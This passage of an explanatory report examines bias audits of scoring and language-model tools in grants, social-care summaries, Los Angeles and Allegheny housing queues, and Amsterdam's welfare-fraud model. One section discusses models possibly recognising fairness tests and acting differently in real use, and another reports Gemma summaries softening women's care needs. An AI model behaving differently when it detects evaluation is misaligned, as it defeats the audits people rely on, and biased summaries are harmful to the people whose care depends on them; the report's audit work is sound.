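The researchers also found a mistake in one of their checks. With one rewording of the instructions, Black applicants received an average rating of 3.01 and White applicants 3.43, although the original wording produced almost no gap. But the Black names ended up on weaker applications, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications. A charity that only compared average awards by ethnicity could make this mistake in either direction.

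### When a model recognises the test

In the transparent rankings, the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. The models may be unbiased, or they may have detected a fairness test and responded as they were trained to, in which case they might behave differently with real appeals.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested what the models recognised by showing each one its earlier request in a new session and asking what the request was for. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89 per cent of the transparent sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. When they chose from a list of possible answers, the figures rose to 100 and 70 per cent. However, they also chose "fairness test" for 74 per cent of similar sets that contained no racial or gender comparison, so the list probably suggested the answer.

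This doesn't prove that recognition caused the ties. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described 89 per cent of those sets as fairness tests. Perhaps they gave equal ranks to applications with the same content, as the instructions allowed. Recognition and identical content always occurred together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. In Lukk's results, models that shared money equally between different names rarely did so between different causes of hardship. That fits training aimed at race and gender, but equal shares are also the right answer when only the name differs.

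Finding no bias in a test that a model can recognise as a fairness test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, in which no two appeals are the same. The problem is smaller for audits that show a model one application at a time, as in the Texas study, because the models never described single applications as fairness tests in their own words. But models can also infer who is writing from cues other than names. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examined responses to different ways of writing and found that two models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for government benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility.

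### Care notes with only the gender changed

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London council, in which social workers described older people's care needs. The records dated from 2010 to 2020 and were between 200 and 500 words long. Rickman used the language model Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each. He left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. This left 617 people with an average age of 82.

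Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019.

Gemma described women's needs more mildly. The table shows how often selected terms appeared in its 3,702 summaries for each gender.

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
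| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one of the clearest pairs, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Overall, Gemma used about 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms for men than for women. All four models very rarely invented diagnoses, so the difference came mainly from leaving out or softening women's problems.

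Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or individual words. The 2019 models showed some differences, but less consistently than Gemma. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study with the Dutch benefits agency UWV, also found little bias in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though both models favoured some groups when making decisions. Bias in summaries therefore depends on the model, and testing a model's decisions may not reveal whether its summaries are biased.

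### How a milder summary could affect care

Care records can span decades, so a social worker may rely on a summary. In another of Rickman's pairs, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. The matching summary for a woman described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A manager deciding whom to visit first could reasonably choose the man. Whoever later assessed the woman might also ask fewer questions about her mobility, and the council might offer her fewer hours of help.

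An in-person visit could correct this first impression, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a complete correction. The study compared texts and did not measure social workers' decisions, so the effect on care remains unknown. Summaries are also harder for staff to review than scores. Staff can reject a score that looks wrong, but to see what a summary has left out they have to return to the full notes, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

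LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) states that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, though it is unclear which ones. Councils also use AI to turn recorded conversations into case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found such transcription tools in 85 local authorities' social care services, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

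### Whether newer models do better

Google responded that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. No one appears to have published a repeat of the care-notes test on newer models, so it is not known whether Google has fixed the problem. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) describe artificial hospital notes for 70 patients. Their team at NHS England released the notes for testing tools such as summarisers, and the notes could also be used for a similar comparison.

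Research on related tasks gives mixed results. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined summaries of life stories and found that larger models did not necessarily fix problems in how the summaries represented race and gender. For example, the summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for White women. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that current models had stable sex biases in their medical judgements, and that these biases differed between models.

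By contrast, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons across 17 models that assessed patients' pain and recommended treatment. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise, but part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the same patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses.

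Young and Matthews also explain why a changed answer is not always evidence of bias. Gender-swap tests of emergency triage, such as *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), count how often a model's decision changes with the patient's gender. In one such audit of five models, the rate ranged from 9.9 to 43.8 per cent. But a separate study of clinical decisions found that models gave a different answer to an unchanged request 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of the time. A council testing its own tool should therefore summarise the same notes several times before changing the gender, to see how much the summaries vary without that change. Rickman has published the code for the comparison and about 400 artificial case notes, so a council could run it without sharing anyone's records.

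## Housing: priority scores for homeless people in Los Angeles and Allegheny County

Homeless people in Los Angeles have usually had to answer a questionnaire of personal questions from a case manager, sometimes at their first meeting. The case manager turns the answers into a score, which helps housing staff decide whom to offer a subsidised home. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, used the same questionnaire until 2020, when it switched to a score that a computer calculates from government records.

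### An interview worth up to 17 points

The questionnaire is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which two consultancies, OrgCode and Community Solutions, released in 2013. According to the CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), OrgCode wanted to replace older methods, such as housing people first come, first served or as a reward for good behaviour. The team, made up of university researchers mainly from USC and UCLA, spent three years studying the tool with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city and county agency.

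The VI-SPDAT spread partly because of federal funding rules. Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the local networks it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and prioritise the most vulnerable, but it did not prescribe a particular tool. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* notes that HUD listed the VI-SPDAT in a 2015 report as one way to meet the requirement, but warned that there was little evidence yet for such tools. By then more than a quarter of the roughly 400 local networks reported using the VI-SPDAT.

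A case manager reads the questions aloud. In the version for young people, *Vulnerability Index* (2020), the interviewer begins by explaining that the assessment takes about 15 minutes, needs only yes-or-no answers and lets people skip questions. Former clients in Allegheny County described assessments closer to 45 minutes long. The questions cover hospital visits, drug use, debts, violence, and whether the person has planned activities that make them happy.

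The adult version used in Los Angeles has 16 components, each worth 0 or 1. People aged 60 or over get an extra point, so the total runs from 0 to 17. Several questions can share a point. Someone who has been attacked since becoming homeless gets one point for risk of harm, and still gets only one if she has also tried to harm herself in the past year. Some points depend on a cut-off, so four ambulance rides in six months earn a point but three on their own do not.

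When a flat became available, staff called matchers looked for people who met the building's rules, for example on age or military service, starting with those who had the highest scores. "We filter our 17s, our 16s, and 15s," one of them told The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. Among adults who scored 17, more than 33 per cent were listed as matched to a home and waiting to move in, compared with less than 9 per cent of those who scored 11. A charity could also ask LAHSA for an exception, as one did for a client with terminal cancer who had not been homeless long enough to score highly.

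A high score also doesn't show what kind of help would work. Many US communities gave people with 8 points or more permanent supportive housing (a subsidised home with support services) and those below 8 a temporary rent subsidy or nothing. The CESTTRR team points out that some high scorers manage well with a temporary subsidy. The VI-SPDAT was only meant to measure how vulnerable someone was, unlike ARMMAN's index in India, which was designed to estimate what a call would change for each mother.

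### Who received the highest scores

The Markup obtained LAHSA's survey data through a public records request and analysed more than 130,000 interviews from 2016 to 2022. Its main article, *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*, reports how often each group reached the highest of three priority levels.

| Share in the highest priority group | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
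| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

For young people in 2021, Black interviewees' impact ratio was 0.69 (46 divided by 67), well below the 0.8 rule of thumb used in US employment. For adults over the whole period, it was 0.81. The gaps were slightly smaller when The Markup accounted for age, sex, military service, district and year.

Black adults scored lower than White adults on every component, so no single question was responsible for the racial gap in scores. The gap was widest for substance use, where 24 per cent of Black adults and 35 per cent of White adults received a point. It was 8 percentage points for physical health, and 7 points each for mental health and use of emergency services. Among young people, 30 per cent of Black interviewees and 45 per cent of White interviewees received the mental health point.

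The groups scored differently, but that doesn't show whether the tool was biased. White people who become homeless might be in worse health on average, for example if Black people more often become homeless because of high rents or discrimination. Settling this requires comparing the scores with what happened to people afterwards.

The effect on housing is also uncertain. According to a 2018 LAHSA report, Black people made up a slightly larger share of those in its permanent housing programmes than of the homeless population, while Latino people were slightly underrepresented. LAHSA told The Markup that researchers had found no sign of the scoring gaps in housing placements. The Markup could not check this, because the data listed only each person's latest status and did not separate people housed through the queue from those who had found a home themselves. Even if placements were balanced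 overall, Black applicants could still have waited longer than others in equal need.

### Telling a stranger

VI-SPDAT scores depend on what people are willing to disclose. If someone denies using drugs because they fear punishment, their answer scores the same as a truthful "no". The scores may therefore understate the needs of people with the most reason to distrust officials.

Chantel Jones, a Black woman who spent most of four years in a shelter on Los Angeles's Skid Row, scored too low for housing at her first survey interview. Her case manager could not tell her why. A couple of years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted, and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score went up, and about a year later she moved into a studio flat.

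One case can't show how common this is, but other evidence supports the explanation. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, told The Markup that Black people are more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police, perhaps because the questions carry a stigma. In a 2020 survey of 45 service providers, more than two-thirds told the CESTTRR team that the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem, and 52 per cent mentioned clients' trust. Only 6 per cent thought the tool worked "very well" for Black clients, though only 13 per cent thought so for White clients. Staff also told the researchers that many interviews took place at the first meeting, when clients might still be in shock from losing their last place to stay.

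Secrecy about the scores made it harder for clients to protect their interests. LAHSA instructed case managers, "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS", so that clients would not feel reduced to a number. A client could ask for a new assessment, but only if she knew a score existed and suspected it was too low. One client told the CESTTRR team that she had not realised she was taking an assessment.

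Case managers, on the other hand, knew how the points worked. A matcher described some as notorious for giving everyone on their caseload a 17, while others had started the job a week earlier and had no training. The number of adults in the data also jumps between scores of 7 and 8, the point at which staff using the survey were supposed to consider permanent supportive housing. The Markup did not investigate the cause, but some interviewers may have found one more point for people who were just short. A client's place in the queue could therefore depend on her case manager's knowledge of the system as well as her own circumstances.

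### How well the scores predicted harm

The CESTTRR team linked 71,747 interviews from July 2015 to October 2018 to county records for the following two years, which allowed it to make the comparison that The Markup could not. Community advisers helped the team define harm, which included an emergency or hospital visit at a county facility, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or death.

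The VI-SPDAT's AUC for predicting later harm was 0.54. The AUC measures how often a person who later came to harm scored higher than one who did not, across all such pairs, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

The team then looked only at people who did come to harm, and measured the average gap between the risk the tool had predicted for them and 100 per cent. The gap was 54 percentage points for White clients, and it was larger by 5.9 points for Black clients and 3.2 points for Latino clients. This is much better evidence of bias than the difference in scores, because everyone in the comparison had suffered one of the recorded harms.

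The measure still depends on what the county records. A jail booking counts as harm, so if the police arrest Black people more readily, part of the gap reflects policing. An arrest is bad for a homeless person whatever the reason for it, but it is less clear that being arrested should move her ahead of someone in worse health. The measure also misses most illness that never leads to a visit to a county facility.

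The researchers used a computer to find better questions and weights. A version designed only for accuracy had an AUC of 0.64 but still favoured White clients. After they adjusted it for fairness, the AUC fell to 0.60 and the gaps shrank to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 for Latino clients. The computer selected only nine questions, but the community advisers wanted others restored, and the final version has 19. A recent detention of more than 24 hours adds five points to the score, and a recent hospital stay adds one.

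The improvement in accuracy is modest. Of the people in the new scoring's top tenth, 57 per cent came to harm, compared with 49 per cent of those in the old scoring's top tenth. The team also built a model that used about 100 pieces of information, including county health and justice records, and had an AUC of 0.83. Part of its advantage probably comes from using past contact with county services to predict future contact with them. A sick person who avoids hospitals would look safe in both the prediction and the recorded outcome.

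The team also changed how case managers should conduct the interview. They should now wait until they have built some trust, find a private place, check that the client isn't hungry or exhausted, and ask whether she would prefer a different interviewer. Several sensitive questions now come with an assurance that answering "yes" will not lead to punishment. In a pilot with 49 clients, 98 per cent were comfortable with the process. Of the 30 who remembered the old survey, 55 per cent preferred the new one.

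But the researchers did not keep the pilot clients' answers, so they could not test whether people disclosed more. They calculated the gains in accuracy and fairness from answers to the old questions, given in old-style interviews. If the new wording increases disclosure more in some groups than in others, the weights may no longer be right.

### What Los Angeles changed

Soon after The Markup's investigation, the city council unanimously told LAHSA to produce a plan for a fairer system by April 2023. LAHSA had not delivered one by early 2024, according to a follow-up by The Markup, but it had reduced the score's influence. Under Los Angeles CES's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), an adult qualifies for priority with any score of 8 or more, or if staff make a case for them at a meeting. How long people have been homeless or enrolled in a programme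 can determine the order among those who qualify.

These rules make small differences in the score much less important, but they create other obstacles. Applicants must be enrolled in a participating programme and, with few exceptions, have proof of identity and a verified social security number on file, which used to be only an advantage. Having these documents ready lets staff fill a flat quickly, but people who avoid shelters or have lost everything in a street clearance may not have them. For new buildings, staff notify twice as many people as there are flats, and the landlord processes applications in the order they arrive. This brings back an element of first come, first served, which the VI-SPDAT was supposed to replace.

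The revised questionnaire took longer. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a notice for courses in April 2026, describes a 19-item tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults. Scores by race under the new tool do not seem to be public yet, so we cannot tell whether the predicted improvement has happened.

The organisations around the tool have also changed. LAist's *LA County launches new homelessness department* reports that a new county department is taking over from LAHSA. LAHSA says HUD announced on 11 June 2026 that it would immediately suspend all funding to the agency and to the Los Angeles network. If HUD doesn't restore the money, fewer homes will be available to people in the queue.

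### Allegheny County's score from records

Allegheny County dropped the VI-SPDAT because it found in 2018 that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, and because former clients worried that the long interview could retraumatise people. In August 2020 the county introduced the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which needs no interview if the county already has enough data about a person.

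The AHA uses three trained models, each of which predicts one event in the next 12 months: a stay in jail, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, or at least four emergency room visits. The last two count only if Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for them. The models use county records on health, courts, jail, child welfare and earlier homelessness, together with age, gender, household and neighbourhood data, but not race. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20, and the county combines the three scores into a final score from 1 to 10.

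An applicant doesn't have to tell a stranger about her drinking to get a high score, but she also has less influence over the result. She can decide what to say in an interview, whereas a computer calculates this score from her file without her input, and she may not know that an old record is wrong or missing. The three events are proxies for need, and a woman who sleeps in her car and never goes to hospital may have few of the records that would raise her score.

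Allegheny County tries to avoid missing such people by using a short survey, the Alt-AHA, made up of the most predictive VI-SPDAT questions. Staff must use it for people whose county file is less than 90 days old, who have recently moved to the county or lived there on and off, or who are fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. The computer still calculates an AHA score, and the county uses the higher of the two scores.

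### Whether the racial gap closed

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. (A different team studied the county's child-protection tool.) The paper counted a person as served if she enrolled with a housing provider, although some who enrolled never moved into a home.

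The old questionnaire gave White clients higher priority scores on average, 8.4 points to Black clients' 7.5. Black and White clients with the same score were equally likely to receive a service, so the gap seems to have come from the scores and not from how staff used them. After the switch to the AHA, Black clients had the higher average, 7.1 out of 10 to White clients' 6.6.

The gap in services hardly moved.

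| Share of clients served | Black | White | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the VI-SPDAT | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 points | 0.82 |
| With the AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

Staff did follow the new score, and people with high AHA scores became more likely to receive a service, which had not been the case before. But this helped Black and White clients about equally. An independent review before the launch had found that the models worked consistently across racial groups. Cheng and colleagues' results do not contradict that finding, because the remaining gap arose mostly in the process around the models rather than in the models the review tested.

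Much of the gap in service rates between White and Black clients came from the backup survey, the Alt-AHA. Staff used it for 24.5 per cent of White clients and 11.8 per cent of Black clients, mainly because the county had less data on White clients. Of those who took the survey, 30.0 per cent of White clients and 15.4 per cent of Black clients received a service. These figures imply that the rates among clients who did not take it were close, at about 21 per cent for White clients and 20 per cent for Black clients.

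In Allegheny County, White people had less data on record and were more likely to get a second chance at a high score, although people often expect missing data to hurt minorities. Because the county uses the higher of the two scores, even random Alt-AHA scores would raise people's final scores on average. Without the Alt-AHA, however, newcomers and people fleeing violence could look low-risk merely because the county knew little about them. A fairer rule might use the survey score alone for anyone whose records are too sparse to be reliable.

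The Alt-AHA result is uncertain because only 399 people took the survey. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for eligibility factors such as long-term homelessness and military service, the racial difference was about as large but no longer statistically significant. The pandemic also began shortly before the switch and changed how the county housed people. One of the researchers had led the AHA's development, which could be a reason to doubt a favourable finding, but the study found that the tool did not achieve the hoped-for reduction.

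### What strict order does when places run out

Even if a score is perfectly unbiased, an agency must choose how to use it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple methods. Under strict order, an agency serves everyone in the highest-need category before anyone in the next, and if places run out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance of getting one. Under weighted prioritisation, each category receives a fixed share of the places.

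In an invented example, 100 people need housing. Group X has 40 members and group Y has 60, but more of group X are in the highest-need category. The shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| | People (X + Y) | 40 places, strict order | 40 places, fixed shares | 10 places, strict order | 10 places, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest need | 20 (12 + 8) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle need | 30 (15 + 15) | 20 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
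| Lowest need | 50 (13 + 37) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Group X served | 40 | 55% | 50.2% | 15% | 12.6% |
| Group Y served | 60 | 30% | 33.2% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Ratio of X to Y | | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

If 40 places are allocated in strict order, group X receives 12 in the first category and 10 in the second, enough for two-thirds of its 15 people there. In total, 22 of its 40 people receive a place, or 55 per cent. With only 10 places, the gap between the groups' rates shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 8, but the ratio between them rises from 1.8 to 2.25. Fixed shares keep the ratio near 1.5 in both cases.

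Moon and Guha argue that officials may see little to worry about in the shrinking gap, while a homeless person notices that people in the other group are more than twice as likely to get a home. Both the gap and the ratio are useful. If places were shared in proportion to group size, group Y would receive 24 of 40 places, or 6 of 10. Strict order gives it 18 of 40, or 4 of 10. With 10 places instead of 40, the number of its members who lose out therefore falls from six to two, even though the ratio gets worse.

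In this example the ratio stops growing at 2.25, although they describe its growth as explosive. Once there are 20 places or fewer, all of them go to the first category, and the ratio depends only on who is in it. The ratio can become much larger if that category contains hardly anyone from one group. In their own example, based on a large city's shelter data, families have priority over single adults and 5 per cent of people receive housing. Refugees are then 26 per cent more likely than others to get a place. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults reduces this to 13 per cent.

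The two methods also differ in whose chances fall when more people become homeless. Suppose ten more people join the highest-need category and there are still 40 places. Under strict order, all 30 people in that category get a home, and the chance for someone in the middle category falls from 67 to 33 per cent. Under fixed shares, the middle category is unaffected, but the chance for someone in the highest-need category falls from 100 to 67 per cent.

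### When a more accurate score widens the gap

Real scores have many levels, so an agency can set its cut-off very high. In *The Accuracy Trap* (August 2026), Moon, Tamura and Guha worked out what happens to the ratio as the cut-off rises. They assume that each person has a real level of risk, Z, which follows a bell curve in each group. The two curves have the same width (a standard deviation of 1), but group A's average, μA, is higher than group B's, μB, by Δ = μA − μB.

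The agency doesn't see Z. It sees a score

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε,

where ε is random noise and ρ is the accuracy of the score, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). Everyone whose score is above the threshold t gets help, so fewer places mean a higher t. The ratio of the two groups' chances is D = P(Y > t in group A) / P(Y > t in group B). For high thresholds, Moon and colleagues show that

D ∝ exp(t·ρ·Δ),

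where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The result comes from the shape of the bell curve. At the threshold t, the height of a group's curve is proportional to exp(−(t − ρμ)²/2), where μ is that group's average. Dividing one group's height by the other's cancels the t² terms and leaves exp(t·ρ·Δ) times a factor that doesn't depend on t. Far out in the tail, the number of people above the threshold follows the height of the curve closely enough for the same rule to hold.

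In their simulation, the averages are 0.8 and 0.3, so Δ is 0.5. The bell curves give these ratios:

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate score (ρ = 1) | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Weak score (ρ = 0.4) | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With the accurate score, about a third of people qualify at a threshold of 1 and fewer than one in 100 at a threshold of 3. Fewer people qualify with the weak score at the same threshold, so it is fairer to compare the two scores with an equal number of places. If 5 per cent of people get help, the accurate score selects 7.4 per cent of group A and 2.6 per cent of group B, a ratio of 2.8. The weak score selects about 6 and 4 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. Its random errors spread the places more evenly because they raise some people from group B above the threshold.

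Moon and colleagues conclude that removing bias from a model cannot solve this problem, and that the case for very accurate ranking is weaker than researchers have assumed. But if the score measures real need, the agency wants the needier group to get a larger share. In the same simulation with 5 per cent of places, average risk is about 2.7 among people chosen using the accurate score, about 1.4 among those chosen using the weak one, and 0.55 in the whole population. The weak score makes access more equal by giving homes to many people who need them less.

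For example, in one of their own tests, they trained a model to predict deaths from breast cancer and imagined that 5 per cent of patients could get priority. The model selected 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of White patients, because Black patients had a higher predicted risk of dying. Adding noise reduced the ratio between these two rates. Few people would consider that an improvement if the predictions were right and priority meant faster treatment.

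The argument is much stronger when the measured gap is false. VI-SPDAT scores made White clients look needier than Black clients who went on to suffer as much harm or more. If better training had made every interviewer apply the questionnaire identically, the scores would have become more consistent, and the false gap would have had more effect on who reached the top of the queue. The VI-SPDAT's low accuracy did not protect Black clients as noise does in the model, because the model assumes that errors affect both groups equally, while the questionnaire's errors fell more heavily on one group.

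### Lotteries and reserved shares

Moon and colleagues suggest putting everyone above a certain score into one band and drawing lots within it. How much useful information this discards depends on how accurate the score is. The revised Los Angeles scoring has an AUC of 0.60, so it ranks someone who will come to harm below someone who won't about four times in ten. Ranking a 15 above a 14 is therefore already close to a lottery, though it isn't described as one. A draw would discard more useful information with the records-based model, which has an AUC of 0.83.

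An open draw has other advantages. Anyone can understand the rule and check that the agency followed it, and a case manager gains nothing by raising a score from 12 to 17 when both are in the band. Case managers would still be tempted to raise scores at the edge of the band, where the Los Angeles data already show a jump at 8. A draw also gives everyone in the band some chance each time, while strict order can pass over the same person for years as people with higher scores join the queue. But if each draw housed one in ten people in the band, a person would still have a 43 per cent chance of being without a home after eight draws.

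Reserved shares work better where an agency wants to guarantee some homes to each category and can explain why. In the example with 10 homes, reserving shares moves five of them from people with the highest need to people with less. That is hard to defend if the five people who miss out are likely to die on the street. It is easier to defend if the categories are imprecise, or if people in the middle category will become much sicker without help. The agency also has to reassign homes that a category can't use, or they will stand empty.

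Moon and Guha acknowledge that a pure lottery may be ethically or politically impossible when some people's needs are far more urgent than others'. A mixed system could first house the few people in immediate danger, as Los Angeles's exceptions allow, and then hold a lottery for everyone else who qualifies. The lottery would still leave out people who don't meet the entry rules, including those who cannot produce the required documents.

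## Welfare checks: Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair and open model

Los Angeles and Allegheny County used their housing tools to direct help to people with high scores. Welfare offices score people to decide whom to investigate, so a high score can lead to requests for bank statements, a summons to the office or an unannounced home visit. Amsterdam worked on such a tool, called Smart Check, from 2019 to 2023. The city tested it for bias before using it, showed outsiders how it worked, and abandoned it after a pilot.

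### What the city wanted to avoid

In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. It is unclear how much the algorithm contributed, because officials also chose parents to investigate in other ways.

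Rotterdam's welfare office used a risk score from 2017 to 2021. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, which ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch received higher scores. The model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than picking people at random, and the city never ran the bias test included in its code. Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations on privacy grounds.

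### A score that staff could read

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year. They also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because catching a mistake at the application stage means the person doesn't have to repay benefits later.

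The model used 15 pieces of information, such as earlier benefits, income, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city chose an "explainable boosting machine" so that people could follow the model's reasoning. Rotterdam's model had combined 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, which made it hard to isolate the effect of any one answer. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor, and the curve turns the applicant's value into points for or against an investigation. (Some versions also give points for pairs of factors.) The model adds up the points and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1:

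score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An application needs about 0.24 points in total to reach that score. The table shows an example with an invented applicant, Karin, and invented points.

| Factor | Karin's application | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Same for everyone | −0.40 |
| Earlier benefits | Received welfare two years ago | +0.35 |
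| Assets | €4,000 in savings | +0.45 |
| Addresses on file | Three | +0.30 |
| Income | Small part-time wage | −0.20 |
| Other 11 factors together | | −0.10 |
| Total | | +0.40 |

Her score is 0.60, so the model flags her. If a single address were worth −0.10 points, having only one on file would bring her total to zero and her score to 0.50, and the model would not flag her. A caseworker can see this, and Karin could point out that two of the addresses are out of date. But the table doesn't show why having three addresses should count against an applicant. People who move often may make more mistakes on the form, or investigators may have distrusted them in the past.

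### The first bias test

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could have learned any prejudice in how staff had judged those cases. Officials admitted that staff had some freedom in deciding which cases to label "investigation worthy".

The city then chose to measure fairness by the "false positive share", the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number in that group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that looking only at how often flags were wrong would put too much weight on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

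| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing wrong (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city's measure also makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. These figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7 per cent, its measure would have shown no gap. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34 per cent chance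 of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

To see how the model would do in practice, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

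The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few authorities do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Their bias was smaller overall than the model's, but it gave the city a reason to keep working on the model, because dropping it would not have made the process fair.

### How reweighting works

The team tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. In the common version of this technique, a case's weight is the number of cases expected in its nationality group with the same outcome if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The following example uses 200 invented files.

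| Past cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, nothing wrong | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, nothing wrong | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half the cases in each group are worth investigating, so using other information, such as a person's housing, to guess at nationality doesn't improve the model's predictions. Developers need to know the nationality of the people in the training files, but not of the applicants the finished model assesses. However, the technique removes real differences between groups as well as those caused by prejudice.

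Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as those in the table, and most of the nationality gap disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the disadvantage for full-time parents increased. The gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, as the arithmetic of fairness measures would predict when base rates differ.

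Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing each combination reliably would require enough people in each group, and the groups soon become too small as more characteristics are combined.

### What welfare recipients objected to

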